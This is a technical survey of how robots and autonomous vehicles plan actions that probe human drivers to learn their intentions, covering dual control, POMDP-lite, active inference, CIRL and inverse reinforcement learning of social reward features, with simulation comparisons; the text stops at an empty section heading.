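Control engineers have studied this problem since 1960. They call it *dual control* because each action both moves the system and changes what the controller will know. Hu and Fisac (2022) apply it to robots among people in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*. They explain that the optimal controller probes people only as far as doing so improves its own expected performance. But as with other POMDPs, nobody can compute the exact solution except in the simplest cases.

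Explicit dual control avoids this problem by adding a term that rewards learning, as the 2016 driving planner did. Implicit dual control keeps the original objective and approximates the planning instead. Hu and Fisac do this with a scenario tree. Each branch is a sampled combination of a human type, a human action and a random disturbance, and the robot updates its belief along the branch. The robot can act differently on different branches, so an early action that distinguishes the human types improves its later actions, and the planner picks that early action only because of this improvement.

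With four samples per step, a six-step plan has a tree of 4,096 branches, so Hu and Fisac let the tree branch for only the first few steps. After that, each branch continues without further learning. In their illustration, the tree branches for two steps and continues for four more, which at four samples per step would leave 16 branches. The planner then ignores the value of anything it would learn after the second step. Their theorem proves that the robot's actions can affect its uncertainty about the person, which is called a dual control effect, but not that the robot probes by the right amount.

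In simulated overtaking, they compared this planner with one that has an entropy bonus, whose weight they tuned. Both kept collisions low, but the planner with the bonus consistently did worse on the task. In one run it reduced its uncertainty early but then missed the more efficient way past, on the right. The bonus didn't save computing time either. Both planners took 0.48 seconds per decision with one person nearby and about 4 seconds with three, while the simulation advanced in 0.2-second steps.

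### POMDP-lite

Chen, Frazzoli and colleagues (2016), in *POMDP-lite for Robust Robot Planning under Uncertainty*, kept the bonus and asked how far it can lead a robot from the ideal. A POMDP-lite is a POMDP whose hidden part is either fixed or changes in a fully predictable way, like the dish a cook has decided to make. If the robot knew the hidden value, it would face an ordinary planning problem with nothing hidden. So the robot averages these ordinary problems according to its current belief, adds a bonus, and solves the result as if its belief would never change. It takes one step, updates the belief and starts again. The bonus is the expected change in belief:

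$$\lambda\sum_o P(o)\sum_\theta \big|b_o(\theta)-b(\theta)\big|$$

Here $\lambda$ multiplies the information, so a larger value means more probing. At even odds, the nudge changes the belief by 0.70 on average and staying put changes it by 0.10. The nudge is therefore seven times as informative by this measure, compared with about 28 times by entropy, so this measure gives relatively more weight to weak evidence.

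In the tiger puzzle, with a discount of 0.95 per step, the ideal agent listens until the answers for one door outnumber those for the other by three. A planner that freezes its belief and has no bonus opens a door too soon, after a single listen, because it plans as if more listening would not change its belief. The bonus has to make up for this. With $\lambda$ between 2 and 16, the planner waits for a lead of two. From 17 to 96 it behaves exactly like the ideal agent, and above 96 it listens too long. So a crude bonus can reproduce ideal behaviour over a wide range of weights, at least in a puzzle where all the information is relevant to the one decision.

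The general guarantee is that, with high probability, the robot's policy is worth at most $4\varepsilon$ less than the ideal planner's on all but a limited number of steps. That number grows only polynomially in quantities such as $1/\varepsilon$, but it can still be very large. For ten states, five actions, a discount of 0.95 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula gives four million steps before constants and logarithms, even if trying each action once in each state reveals everything there is to learn. This is an upper limit, so the robot may do well sooner, but the guarantee doesn't ensure good performance during a single lane change lasting seconds.

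The weight that the theorem requires is also impractical. In the tiger puzzle, again ignoring constants, the agent would keep listening until it had heard the tiger behind one door nine more times than behind the other. That takes about 13 listens, each of which subtracts 1 point, to win 10 points. Chen, Frazzoli and colleagues used much smaller weights, tuned in advance. With these weights, a simulated robot arm that had to find a cup by touch succeeded in 98 of 100 trials, compared with 94 for a planner that did not explore.

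The proof also assumes that the bonus for each action shrinks over time, so that the first try is always the most informative. This assumption fits people badly. If a driver slows for one nudge but not the next, the expected change in belief from another nudge falls from 0.70 to 0.42 and then rises to 0.65. Chen, Frazzoli and colleagues show that the assumption holds when the robot learns each action's effects separately by counting outcomes, and when a single try removes the uncertainty. Neither case covers a robot that is working out which of a few types a driver is when drivers react noisily.

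### Active inference

Active inference is a theory of perception and action from neuroscience that puts learning and wanting into one quantity. The modeller describes what the agent wants as a probability distribution over outcomes, $\tilde P(o)$, in which preferred outcomes are more probable. The agent then favours actions $u$ with a low *expected free energy*. Leaving out terms for learning the model itself, the definition that Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, give comes to

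$$G(u)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(b_o\,\|\,b)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \tilde P(o)\big]$$

The first expectation is the expected information gain and the second is how well the expected outcomes match the preferred ones. Both are in nats, the unit of information under natural logarithms, so the agent can add them directly. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) contrasts this with earlier work, which often added information gain ad hoc and justified it only by intuition.

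The common unit determines how the agent should combine the two terms, but not how much a nudge is worth. At even odds, the nudge gains about 0.28 nats. If the modeller makes an undisturbed drive twice as probable as a drive with a nudge in it, the penalty for nudging is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, and the robot does not nudge. If the ratio is 5 to 4, the penalty is 0.22 nats and the robot nudges. The robot nudges only if the ratio is below about 1.3 to 1, and the theory does not determine whether the ratio for a motorway is above or below that.

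Researchers usually set this ratio through a precision parameter, which controls how sharply the preferences favour better outcomes, as in *An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits* (2021). Wei points out that if $\tilde P(o)$ is proportional to $\exp(\kappa R(o))$, the agent in effect maximises $R$ plus $1/\kappa$ times the information gain, so $1/\kappa$ takes the place of the earlier weight $\lambda$.

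Wei also proves a sense in which expected free energy approximates the ideal planner. Adding information gain to the reward of a planner that expects to learn nothing more compensates for part of what it loses by ignoring its future learning, and so tightens the limit on how far it can fall short. But the proof assumes that preferences are strong enough to keep information from distracting the agent, and that every step gains at least 2 nats. The second assumption fails when the robot is only finding out which of two types a driver belongs to, because that can yield at most 0.69 nats in total. The no-regret proof in *Curiosity is Knowledge* (2026) needs nearly the opposite condition on preferences, a weight on information large enough to outweigh the expected cost. Both conditions are reasonable for the results they support, but together they mean that the modeller can set the weight on information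 too low or too high.

*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) criticises information-gain bonuses more strongly. It studies agents that learn how a small artificial world works by trying actions in it, with no people involved. After $N$ tries of an action, the possible error in its estimated value is still of order $1/\sqrt N$, but the information gain from another try has shrunk to order $1/N$. At 100 tries, ignoring constants, the error is a tenth and the gain is a hundredth. The bonus therefore fades while the agent could still be badly wrong, and with constant probability the agent permanently abandons the best action. Taking the square root of the information gain fixes this, but for a fixed reward the agent then has no better guarantee than methods that just count visits.

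The result reverses when the goals change in response to what the agent has already learned. Information about the world then stays useful whatever the next goal is, whereas a method that explored only for the old goal can fail badly. A household robot that will get new jobs from the same family is perhaps closer to this case than a car that meets a driver once.

### A price that falls with uncertainty

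In the controller that Wang and colleagues propose, both the incentive to probe and the safety margin depend on the robot's belief about the other driver. The controller describes a driver by a single number, from cooperative to aggressive, and the belief is a bell curve over that number with variance $v$. *Clarity* is $1/(1+v)$, and ambiguity is the remainder, $v/(1+v)$. The planner minimises an ordinary cost $J$ plus $\lambda$ times the average ambiguity it predicts over the plan. $J$ covers speed, control effort, falling short of the goal and breaches of the safety margin.

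The margin itself is

$$h_{\text{safe}}+k\,v$$

where $k$ is a constant, and the average clearance in the worst 5% of predicted outcomes has to be at least this large. When the variance falls from 1 to 0.25, the extra buffer shrinks to a quarter. The limit is soft, though. The planner may breach it for a price.

Wang and colleagues then bound what the robot can spend on information. Let $U^*$ be the plan the robot chooses, $U^0$ the plan it would choose without the information term, and $A(U)$ the average ambiguity predicted for a plan. Since $U^*$ has the lowest total, up to a solver error $\varepsilon$,

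$$J(U^*)+\lambda A(U^*)\le J(U^0)+\lambda A(U^0)+\varepsilon$$

and therefore

$$J(U^*)-J(U^0)\le\lambda\big[A(U^0)-A(U^*)\big]+\varepsilon\le\lambda\,\frac{v}{1+v}+\varepsilon$$

The last step holds because the predicted variance never rises, so the predicted ambiguity lies between zero and its current value. Apart from solver error, probing can add at most $0.5\lambda$ to the cost when the current variance is 1, and at most $0.2\lambda$ when it is 0.25.

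This limits how much the controller can worsen $J$ to gain information, but it doesn't show that the information is worth it. The controller could worsen $J$ by up to $0.5\lambda$ to learn about a driver who doesn't affect its route, and some of that could come from breaching the safety margin, since $J$ includes breaches. The limit also starts over each time the robot replans. The same argument works when an entropy bonus replaces clarity, where it limits the loss to $\lambda$ times the planner's current entropy.

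A second theorem compares the controller with one that knows the driver's true number. Over $T$ rounds of planning, if $A_T$ is the expected total of the remaining ambiguity, the expected gap is at most

$$C_1A_T+C_2\sqrt{T A_T}$$

plus the accumulated solver error. If ambiguity stays at 0.5 for 100 rounds, $A_T$ is 50 and the square root is about 71. Cutting the ambiguity tenfold reduces the first term tenfold but the second only to about 22, so errors about the driver linger in the bound after most of the ambiguity has gone. $C_1$ contains $\lambda$, which means that a stronger incentive to probe improves the bound only if it removes enough ambiguity to pay for itself.

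This analysis depends on the theorem's assumption that the robot's squared error is, on average, no larger than the variance $v$. But the controller updates $v$ with a Kalman filter, so how much $v$ falls depends on the plan and the sensors, and hardly at all on what the driver does in response. If no value of the number the robot is estimating fitted the driver's behaviour, $v$ would still fall and the robot would keep a smaller safety margin. The controller did well in simulation, but the simulated drivers did have such a number.

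### When the reward is the person's own

A kitchen robot, unlike a merging car, has no aim of its own. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the robot's situation as a game, called CIRL, in which the person and the robot receive the same reward, $R(s,a_H,a_R;\theta)$, but only the person knows $\theta$. If the robot learns that the person wants coffee, it tries to get coffee for them, not for itself. Because it receives more reward when it serves the person better, it has a reason to learn $\theta$ even without a bonus for doing so.

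The person also gains from being understood, and this changes how they act. In one example, the person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot initially considers every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. With only that information, its best choice would be 50 of each, worth 50. If it can first watch the person's choice, and the person chooses knowing that the robot will learn from it, the robot's output is worth about 68 on average.

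Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, a slight preference for staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to the person and one of each is worth 1.00, so somebody working alone would make two staples. The robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of both, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. The best policy is to make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, while a person who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5. A robot using ordinary IRL assumes that the person is ignoring it, so it misreads people who are trying to help it.

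Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that finding the best pair of policies amounts to solving a POMDP for one imaginary coordinator who instructs both players. This is far easier than the general problem of two players with private information, but at each step the coordinator must choose a rule that assigns the person an action for every possible preference. With three actions and ten possible preferences, there are 59,049 such rules. A more serious problem is that the reduction assumes the person can be programmed, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede is clearly infeasible. If a person and a robot haven't agreed on what a gesture means, each may respond sensibly to a policy the other isn't following.

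Later work addresses both difficulties. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) presents algorithms that let the two players learn near-optimal policies separately over repeated encounters. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games in which a person who teaches and a robot that expects to be taught settle the goal in a single step. A robot that considered only how well actions do the task would see the ones that settle the goal as equivalent. On scale, *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier games of this kind had around ten possible rewards or fewer, while its own environment has about $10^{400}$.

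### What each approach assumes about the person

| Approach | The person's internal state | How the person acts |
|---|---|---|
| Dual control with a scenario tree | May change during the encounter | Noisily rational, in response to the robot |
| POMDP-lite, applied to drivers | One of a few intentions, fixed for the encounter | According to the intention and the last few moves |
| Active inference | Whatever the modeller specifies | Whatever the modeller specifies |
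| Clarity controller | One fixed number | In a roughly linear way, with random noise |
| CIRL | A fixed reward that the person knows | To maximise the shared reward, by teaching if that helps |

CIRL assumes the most about the person, who must know what they want, share the robot's goal and think about what the robot will conclude. Strangers in traffic do not share the robot's goal. A driver who wants to keep their place in a queue has a reason to seem less willing to give way than they are, and a robot that treated this behaviour as teaching would underestimate that willingness. The other approaches treat the person as part of the robot's surroundings, someone who reacts to probing but does not care what the robot learns.

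The approaches also differ in how they treat the discomfort that probing causes. In CIRL, annoying or frightening the person also lowers the robot's reward, provided the possible rewards include these effects. In the other approaches, they count only if the designers write them into the task. Even in a driving simulator, Chen, Hsu and Lee found that participants felt unsafe when the robot car switched lanes very close to them. The researchers therefore scaled down the bonus for moves that a careful human driver would seldom make.

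## How inverse reinforcement learning recovers social reward features

In the planners described so far, engineers set the value of information themselves or derived it from the robot's task. Researchers can also apply inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to recordings of human drivers to estimate how much people value information. The estimation is routine, but the amount a manoeuvre can reveal depends on what the driver already believed, which the recordings don't include.

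### Maximum-entropy IRL

Many recent methods are versions of maximum-entropy IRL, which applies the noisily rational model to a whole trajectory $\xi$, such as three seconds of someone's driving. With reward features $f$ and weights $w$, the probability of the trajectory is

$$P(\xi\mid w)=\frac{\exp\big(w\cdot f(\xi)\big)}{Z(w)},\qquad Z(w)=\sum_{\xi'}\exp\big(w\cdot f(\xi')\big)$$

The normalising sum $Z$ runs over every trajectory the driver could have chosen from the same starting point, so a demonstration is evidence of the driver's preferences only in comparison with those alternatives. For example, we learn nothing about whether a driver prefers to stay in lane when concrete barriers on both sides leave no other choice.

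Given $M$ demonstrations, the analyst looks for the weights that maximise the average log-likelihood:

$$L(w)=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big[w\cdot f(\xi_i)-\log Z_i(w)\big]$$

Differentiating $\log Z_i$ gives the average of the features over all the alternatives, each counted in proportion to its predicted probability. The gradient is therefore the observed features minus the expected ones:

$$\nabla L(w)=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big[f(\xi_i)-\sum_{\xi'}P_i(\xi'\mid w)\,f(\xi')\Big]$$

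If the recorded drivers keep longer gaps on average than the model predicts, the algorithm raises the weight on long gaps and predicts again, repeating these steps until the predicted average matches the recorded one.

The name comes from another derivation of the same formula. Many probability models would reproduce the drivers' average speed, average gap and so on. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy because it assumes the least beyond those averages. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this gives the same weights as maximising the likelihood. They also report that Ziebart's method correctly predicted nearly 80% of routes in a held-out sample of Pittsburgh taxi trips.

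The original version measured entropy over whole trajectories, including events outside the demonstrator's control. This biases the model towards risk, because it treats lucky outcomes partly as choices. The bias matters for probing, where the outcome is another driver's reaction. A later version, maximum causal entropy, counts only the randomness in the demonstrator's own actions.

### Estimating an information weight

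Suppose drivers alongside another car either keep their lane or nudge towards the next one. Keeping lane has a task value of 1.0 and an expected information gain of 0.01 bits. Nudging has a task value of 0.7 and a gain of 0.40 bits, as in the earlier example at even odds. With only two options, the model reduces to

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{nudge})}{P(\text{keep})}=0.39\,w_{\text{info}}-0.3\,w_{\text{task}}$$

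If researchers see drivers nudge 60% of the time, the left side is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. With a task weight of 1, the information weight is (0.41 + 0.3)/0.39, or about 1.8. A driver with this weight would give up 1.8 units of task value for one bit of information.

The gradient leads to the same answer. With an information weight of zero, the model predicts that 43% of drivers will nudge, for an average gain of 0.18 bits. The recorded drivers average 0.24 bits, so the algorithm raises the weight to 1.8, where the two averages match.

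But the task weight of 1 was an assumption. One frequency gives one equation with two unknowns, so a task weight of 0 with an information weight of 1.0 fits just as well, as does a task weight of 2 with an information weight of 2.6. Recording more drivers in the same situation would not show which pair is right. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this in terms of the curvature of the likelihood. If the likelihood is flat in some direction, no number of demonstrations from that environment can determine the reward in that direction.

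Software may return a single answer anyway. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, add a penalty on the absolute size of the weights to compensate for errors in the choice of features. In this example, a light penalty of that kind would pick a task weight of 0, as though drivers didn't care about the task, even though nothing in the data favours that answer.

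To determine both weights, the researchers need a situation in which the manoeuvres differ in task value but not in information. Suppose the other driver's intentions are already obvious, so neither manoeuvre reveals anything, but nudging still sacrifices 0.3 units of task value. If drivers nudge 35% of the time there, the task weight is about 2.1 and the information weight about 2.6. These estimates are rough; with 100 drivers in each situation, the 95% interval for the information weight would run from about 1.2 to 4.1.

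The calculation also assumes that all drivers share one reward. The 60% could also come from a population in which six drivers in ten always nudge and the rest never do. Distinguishing the two cases requires repeated observations of the same driver. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their own method gives an average over the people in the data.

### When the alternatives are continuous

Real drivers have more than two options. Steering and acceleration vary continuously, so the normalising sum becomes an integral over every possible path, which is generally impossible to compute exactly. Levine and Koltun got round this in 2012 by looking only at the shape of the reward close to the demonstration. In one dimension, let $g$ be the slope of the reward at the demonstrated action and $k$ how sharply the reward curves downwards there. If the reward is treated as a parabola, the integral has a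 simple solution, and the probability density of the demonstration is

$$p\approx\sqrt{\frac{k}{2\pi}}\;e^{-g^2/2k}$$

A demonstration's likelihood is high when the reward function's slope there is near zero and its curvature is large. The method therefore searches for reward weights that put each demonstration near the top of a sharp peak in the reward.

Wu and colleagues object that this requires demonstrations to be close to optimal, which everyday driving often isn't. They add that the slopes and curvatures take a long time to compute for long trajectories. The method also has a problem with probing, because the parabola around a nudge compares it with slightly bigger and smaller nudges but not with staying in lane. It therefore largely ignores how often drivers choose to nudge rather than stay in lane, which was the only evidence in the example above.

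Wu and colleagues instead generate a set of representative trajectories and sum over them. Their sampler finds collision-free paths, smooths them into paths a car can follow, and gives each one a range of speeds close to the fastest feasible plan. When two cars' paths are about to cross, it generates speeds both for yielding and for going first, so the sum includes both decisions. On roundabout recordings, this method predicted drivers' behaviour more accurately than the local approximation.

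With sampling, the estimate depends on which trajectories are in the sample. Suppose the sample for the earlier example contains nine nearly identical ways of keeping lane and one nudge. Keeping lane now has nine entries in the sum, so the information weight must be about 7.4 instead of 1.8 to fit the fact that drivers still nudge 60% of the time. Wu and colleagues reduce this bias by dividing the range of feature values into bins and resampling so that each bin holds roughly the same number of trajectories.

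The estimated reward also depends on which trajectories the sampler leaves out. If it discards every trajectory that ends in a collision, the comparison can't show how much drivers want to avoid collisions. Li and colleagues generate 38,115 candidate trajectories for each three-second scene and fix the weight on collisions at −10 instead of estimating it.

### What each social reward feature requires

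The algorithm treats social reward features like any others once the analyst has calculated their values for every candidate trajectory. The harder part is calculating those values, because social features require assumptions about other people, while speed and acceleration can be calculated directly from the trajectory. Some social features require more assumptions than others.

*Courtesy* depends on how much a driver inconveniences someone else. The analyst has to predict how the other driver would respond to each candidate trajectory, including those the demonstrator did not take, and then decide how to measure the inconvenience. Li and colleagues measure it by forced braking, which requires a model of how other people drive but not of what anyone believes.

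*Expression* depends on another person's belief about the demonstrator. A driver who wants to merge may drift towards the line partly so that the driver behind will notice. Li and colleagues call this feature "pride". They take the other driver's belief about how strongly the demonstrator wants to change lanes, and compare that belief before the movement, $b_0$, with the belief after it, $b'$:

$$1-e^{-D_{KL}(b'\,\|\,b_0)}$$

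If the movement raises the other driver's belief that the demonstrator wants to merge from 50% to 89%, the formula gives 0.29. Li and colleagues multiply this value by a factor that rises when the lane change looks safe. They assume that the other driver interprets the movement as the choice of someone who expects the surrounding cars to hold their speed. The formula measures how much the belief changes, not whether it becomes more accurate, so a successful bluff scores as highly as an honest signal.

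*Information-seeking* depends on the demonstrator's own uncertainty about another person. The version that Li and colleagues use, "inquiry", is built on the expected information gain from the other driver's reaction $y$ to the demonstrator's trajectory $\xi$:

$$I(\xi)=\sum_\theta b(\theta)\sum_y P(y\mid\xi,\theta)\,\log\frac{P(y\mid\xi,\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}b(\theta')\,P(y\mid\xi,\theta')}$$

Here $\theta$ is how much the other driver cares about the gap to the car in front. As with courtesy, the analyst needs to know how each kind of driver would react, but also needs $b$, what the demonstrator believed beforehand. Expression also involves an unrecorded belief, but the recording shows the movement that changes it. An information-seeking feature averages over reactions that had not happened yet, weighted by the demonstrator's private expectations.

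A wrong guess about those expectations can change the estimated information weight severalfold. The estimate of 1.8 assumed that drivers thought the other driver was equally likely to be attentive or inattentive. If they had watched the other car for a while and were already 82% sure that its driver was attentive, a nudge would gain only 0.25 bits more than keeping lane, and the same 60% frequency would imply a weight of 2.8. If they were 95% sure, it would imply about 8.

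Li and colleagues had to make assumptions about this. They allow four possible values for the other driver's preference, from −4 to 0, and six for how strongly the other driver might think the demonstrator wants to change lanes, from 0 to 9. They also multiply the information gain by a factor that depends on how safe and advantageous the lane change is. The weight they estimate therefore applies to this product, not to information gain alone.

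The demonstrator may also be wrong about how other drivers react. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) estimate a demonstrator's reward together with the demonstrator's model of how the world works. They point out that, without a further assumption, nobody can distinguish a high reward from false optimism. Suppose a driver wrongly believes that attentive drivers slow for a nudge 95% of the time and distracted ones only 5%. This driver expects a nudge to gain 0.71 bits, so an information weight of 1.0 is enough to produce nudging 60% of the time. Wei and colleagues reduce the problem, but don't remove it, by adding a prior on how accurate the demonstrator's model is.

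### Probing as a means to an end

Even researchers who knew every driver's belief could wrongly infer that a driver values information for its own sake. A driver might place no value on information itself but expect that what a nudge reveals will lead to a better merge, worth 0.71 units on average. Nudging sacrifices 0.3 units now, which leaves an advantage of 0.41, so this driver also nudges 60% of the time. An analyst whose features cover only the present manoeuvre would attribute the whole difference to information and estimate a weight of 1.8. Features computed from a three-second trajectory, for example, would miss a merge that happens five seconds later.

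Both explanations are plausible. An ideal POMDP planner probes even without a reward bonus for gathering information. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) reviews evidence that people find learning rewarding in itself, and that the speed at which their uncertainty falls motivates them more than the amount of uncertainty.

The two kinds of driver would behave differently in other circumstances. The table below uses the merging rewards from the earlier example, 10 for merging ahead of an attentive driver and −30 for merging ahead of a distracted one. These are scaled down so that a nudge at even odds is worth 0.71 units of later reward. The driver who values information for its own sake considers each nudge separately and ignores what comes afterwards.

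| Situation | Nudges if information is valued for itself | Nudges if it only serves the merge |
|---|---|---|
| 11% sure the other driver is attentive | 49% | 43% |
| 50% sure | 60% | 60% |
| 82% sure | 54% | 80% |
| 95% sure | 46% | 45% |
| 50% sure, but leaving at the next exit | 60% | 43% |

The two differ most at 82%, where a nudge helps the merge more than it would at 50% but reveals less. At 95% they are almost impossible to tell apart. The comparison is clearest when the driver is about to leave the motorway, because knowing the neighbour's type then has no practical use.

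### What behaviour cannot determine

A theorem limits what any amount of behaviour in one environment can reveal about people who plan far ahead. Economists have studied the same problem since the 1980s under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that the economists' standard model and maximum-entropy IRL predict identical behaviour. Economists attribute the apparent randomness in people's choices to considerations the researcher can't see.

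Take any reward $r(s,a)$ for action $a$ in state $s$, choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, and form

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\Phi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s')\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ the discount. Kang shows that both rewards produce exactly the same behaviour. Each step adds $\Phi$ for the state the person is in and subtracts the discounted $\Phi$ of the state that follows. Each subtraction cancels the next addition, and only the value of $\Phi$ at the starting state is left, which the person can't change. Magnac and Thesmar proved the converse in 2002: in a given environment with a given discount, two rewards that produce the same behaviour can differ only in this way. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where rewards for events that never occur are also undetermined.

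This bears on probing because, for someone who plans under uncertainty, the state includes a belief. Let $\Phi$ be the entropy of that belief multiplied by any constant $c$. The extra term becomes

$$c\,\big(H(b)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[H(b')]\big)$$

which is the information bonus from the 2016 driving planner, except that it discounts the later entropy. A driver who plans far enough ahead would behave in the same way whether $c$ were zero or a thousand.

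The undiscounted bonus, $c\,(H(b)-H(b'))$, does affect behaviour. It differs from the discounted version by $-c(1-\gamma)H(b')$, a penalty at each step for remaining uncertain. With a discount of 0.95, the penalty is $0.05c$ per bit of uncertainty. But a driver who has to leave a larger gap while unsure about a neighbour faces a similar penalty for purely practical reasons.

If the analyst's model stops after three seconds, the last entropy term has nothing to cancel it, and even the discounted bonus seems to have a measurable weight. That weight is only as credible as the assumption that drivers plan no further ahead. Some people may well be that short-sighted. In a simulated driving task in *Human irrationality*, a far-sighted driver made the same manoeuvre whether they preferred high or low speed, while a short-sighted driver who preferred high speed started to overtake on the right. A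 robot that knew the driver was short-sighted could learn more from them than from the far-sighted driver. But in the simulations, a robot that wrongly assumes noisy rationality can do worse than if it had kept its initial guess. The experiments used simulated people because researchers have no independent record of a real person's reward to compare with an estimate.

Economists often resolve the ambiguity with an *anchor action*, one action in each state whose reward they treat as known. In a classic study of bus maintenance, the anchor was replacing the engine, which had a known price. Kang regards choosing an anchor as a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong anchor still fits the observed behaviour perfectly but may mispredict what people would do if circumstances changed.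 Kang is right if the model only has to describe recorded traffic, but a wrong anchor can mislead an engineer who wants to predict how drivers will treat a new kind of robot car. It is also hard to think of a manoeuvre whose reward is known in every traffic situation.

Researchers who study driving usually assume a short list of reward features. This can make it possible to estimate the features' weights, but the estimates then depend on which features are listed. If the list leaves out the later benefit of merging, inverse reinforcement learning attributes that benefit to the information feature.

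### Data that could separate the explanations

Observing behaviour in more than one environment helps identify the reward, because the rewards that explain the behaviour equally well can differ between environments. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that researchers can recover a reward, up to a constant, by observing the same person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. Sometimes one suitable environment is enough. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grid worlds with the same reward features but different layouts. Teaching in one recovered a reward that worked in both, while teaching in the other left an ambiguity that could cause failures.

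Villin and colleagues have an algorithm choose the environments. It first cycles through all of them to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks whichever should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still unclear. In one test with 100 mazes, a variant that skipped the initial cycle needed 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy that took 100 when the algorithm went through the mazes in turn.

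That variant often selected mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that none of the reachable squares is worth more than another. A driver with no reason to change lanes is similarly informative, because any extra probing must come from something other than the merge. However, the experts in these tests were simulated and followed the noisily rational model exactly. The method would also miss the discounted entropy bonus, which cancels in every environment and so never affects what the driver does.

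These comparisons still depend on knowing what the demonstrators believe. With ten situations and three possible manoeuvres, behaviour supplies 20 independent frequencies, but the reward has 30 unknown values and the person's beliefs about which situation follows each manoeuvre have another 270. Researchers commonly assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true frequencies of these outcomes. Rawat and Rust doubt this, citing laboratory experiments in which people's beliefs departed from Bayes' rule.

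Beliefs are easier to estimate when the reward is known. In a study of professional tennis that Rawat and Rust describe, the researchers could reasonably assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. This let them infer the players' beliefs about their chances from the direction of each serve.

Researchers could apply the same idea in a driving simulator. They could pay participants a fixed amount for each merge, deduct money for delays, and control how much participants see of the other car beforehand. They could also ask participants how likely the other driver is to yield, to check the assumed belief directly. In some trials, knowing the other driver's type would not affect the payment. If participants still probed more in those trials than when there was nothing to learn, that would be evidence that they value information for itself.

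Such an experiment would also have weaknesses. Participants who know that researchers are studying their choices may start trying to teach them, and money doesn't reproduce everything that motivates a driver, such as the fear of a crash. Habit is probably the hardest to rule out. Someone who has learned on real roads that probing usually helps may keep probing in a simulator where it doesn't, and would look just like someone who is curious.

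## Tests with simulated people, and how realistic they are

Researchers usually test a probing planner in simulation first, with a program playing the other driver. This lets them repeat a merge hundreds of times without risking injury. But the program needs a rule for how a driver reacts to a nudge, and the planner needs one for predicting those reactions. If the two rules are the same, the planner may be unsure which type of driver it has met, but it is never wrong about how each type behaves. This favours probing, because the robot draws the right inference from every reaction.

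### Five planners in 5,000 encounters

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues compared the clarity controller, whose safety margin shrinks as its uncertainty about the other driver falls, with four other planners. Each planner attempted 500 lane merges and 500 crossings of an intersection without signals, with one other car and random starting positions.

| Planner | Success, merging | Collisions, merging | Success, intersection | Collisions, intersection |
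|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity controller | 94.6% | 1.2% | 93.2% | 1.4% |
| Dual control by sampling many plans (D-MPPI) | 92.6% | 1.4% | 91.6% | 1.6% |
| Dual control with a scenario tree (ID-SMPC) | 91.4% | 1.6% | 90.4% | 1.6% |
| Information bonus, fixed safety limits (AIG-MPC) | 86.6% | 3.0% | 84.4% | 3.2% |
| Risk limits, no model of driver types (RA-MPPI) | 85.6% | 3.2% | 82.6% | 3.8% |

The clarity controller did best on both measures, but its lead over D-MPPI is small. Over the two scenarios, it succeeded 939 times in 1,000 and D-MPPI 921 times, a difference that could be due to chance. D-MPPI also ran with the settings from its original paper, while Wang and colleagues tuned the other three competing methods on separate runs. The lead over AIG-MPC, which comes from the work of Sadigh and colleagues, is much clearer, at 84 more successes per 1,000. Only 18 of those come from avoiding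 collisions, and the other 66 come from having fewer runs that ended in neither success nor a collision.

D-MPPI also merged faster, taking 5.5 seconds on average against 6.0. The clarity controller took 0.32 seconds to compute each decision when merging and 0.65 seconds at intersections. The simulation advanced in steps of 0.1 seconds, so the controller is not yet fast enough for a real car.

In a further 2,880 runs, Wang and colleagues compared their full controller with versions that had parts removed, while varying the sensor noise and how aggressive the other driver was. The full controller took 5.6 seconds on average and collided in 0.9% of runs. Switching off the adaptive safety margin but keeping the probing raised the average time to 6.2 seconds and more than doubled the collision rate, to 2.1%. A version with a fixed safety margin had the fewest collisions, 0.5%, but took 7.9 seconds.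 A version that treated its best estimate of the driver as certain succeeded in 78.4% of runs and collided in 5.6%.

Each simulated driver has a single aggressiveness number, which the planner estimates. Wang and colleagues don't give the rule that turns this number into braking or accelerating, so it is hard to judge how much of the planner's success depends on the simulated drivers matching its model of them.

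### Probing with a limit on risk

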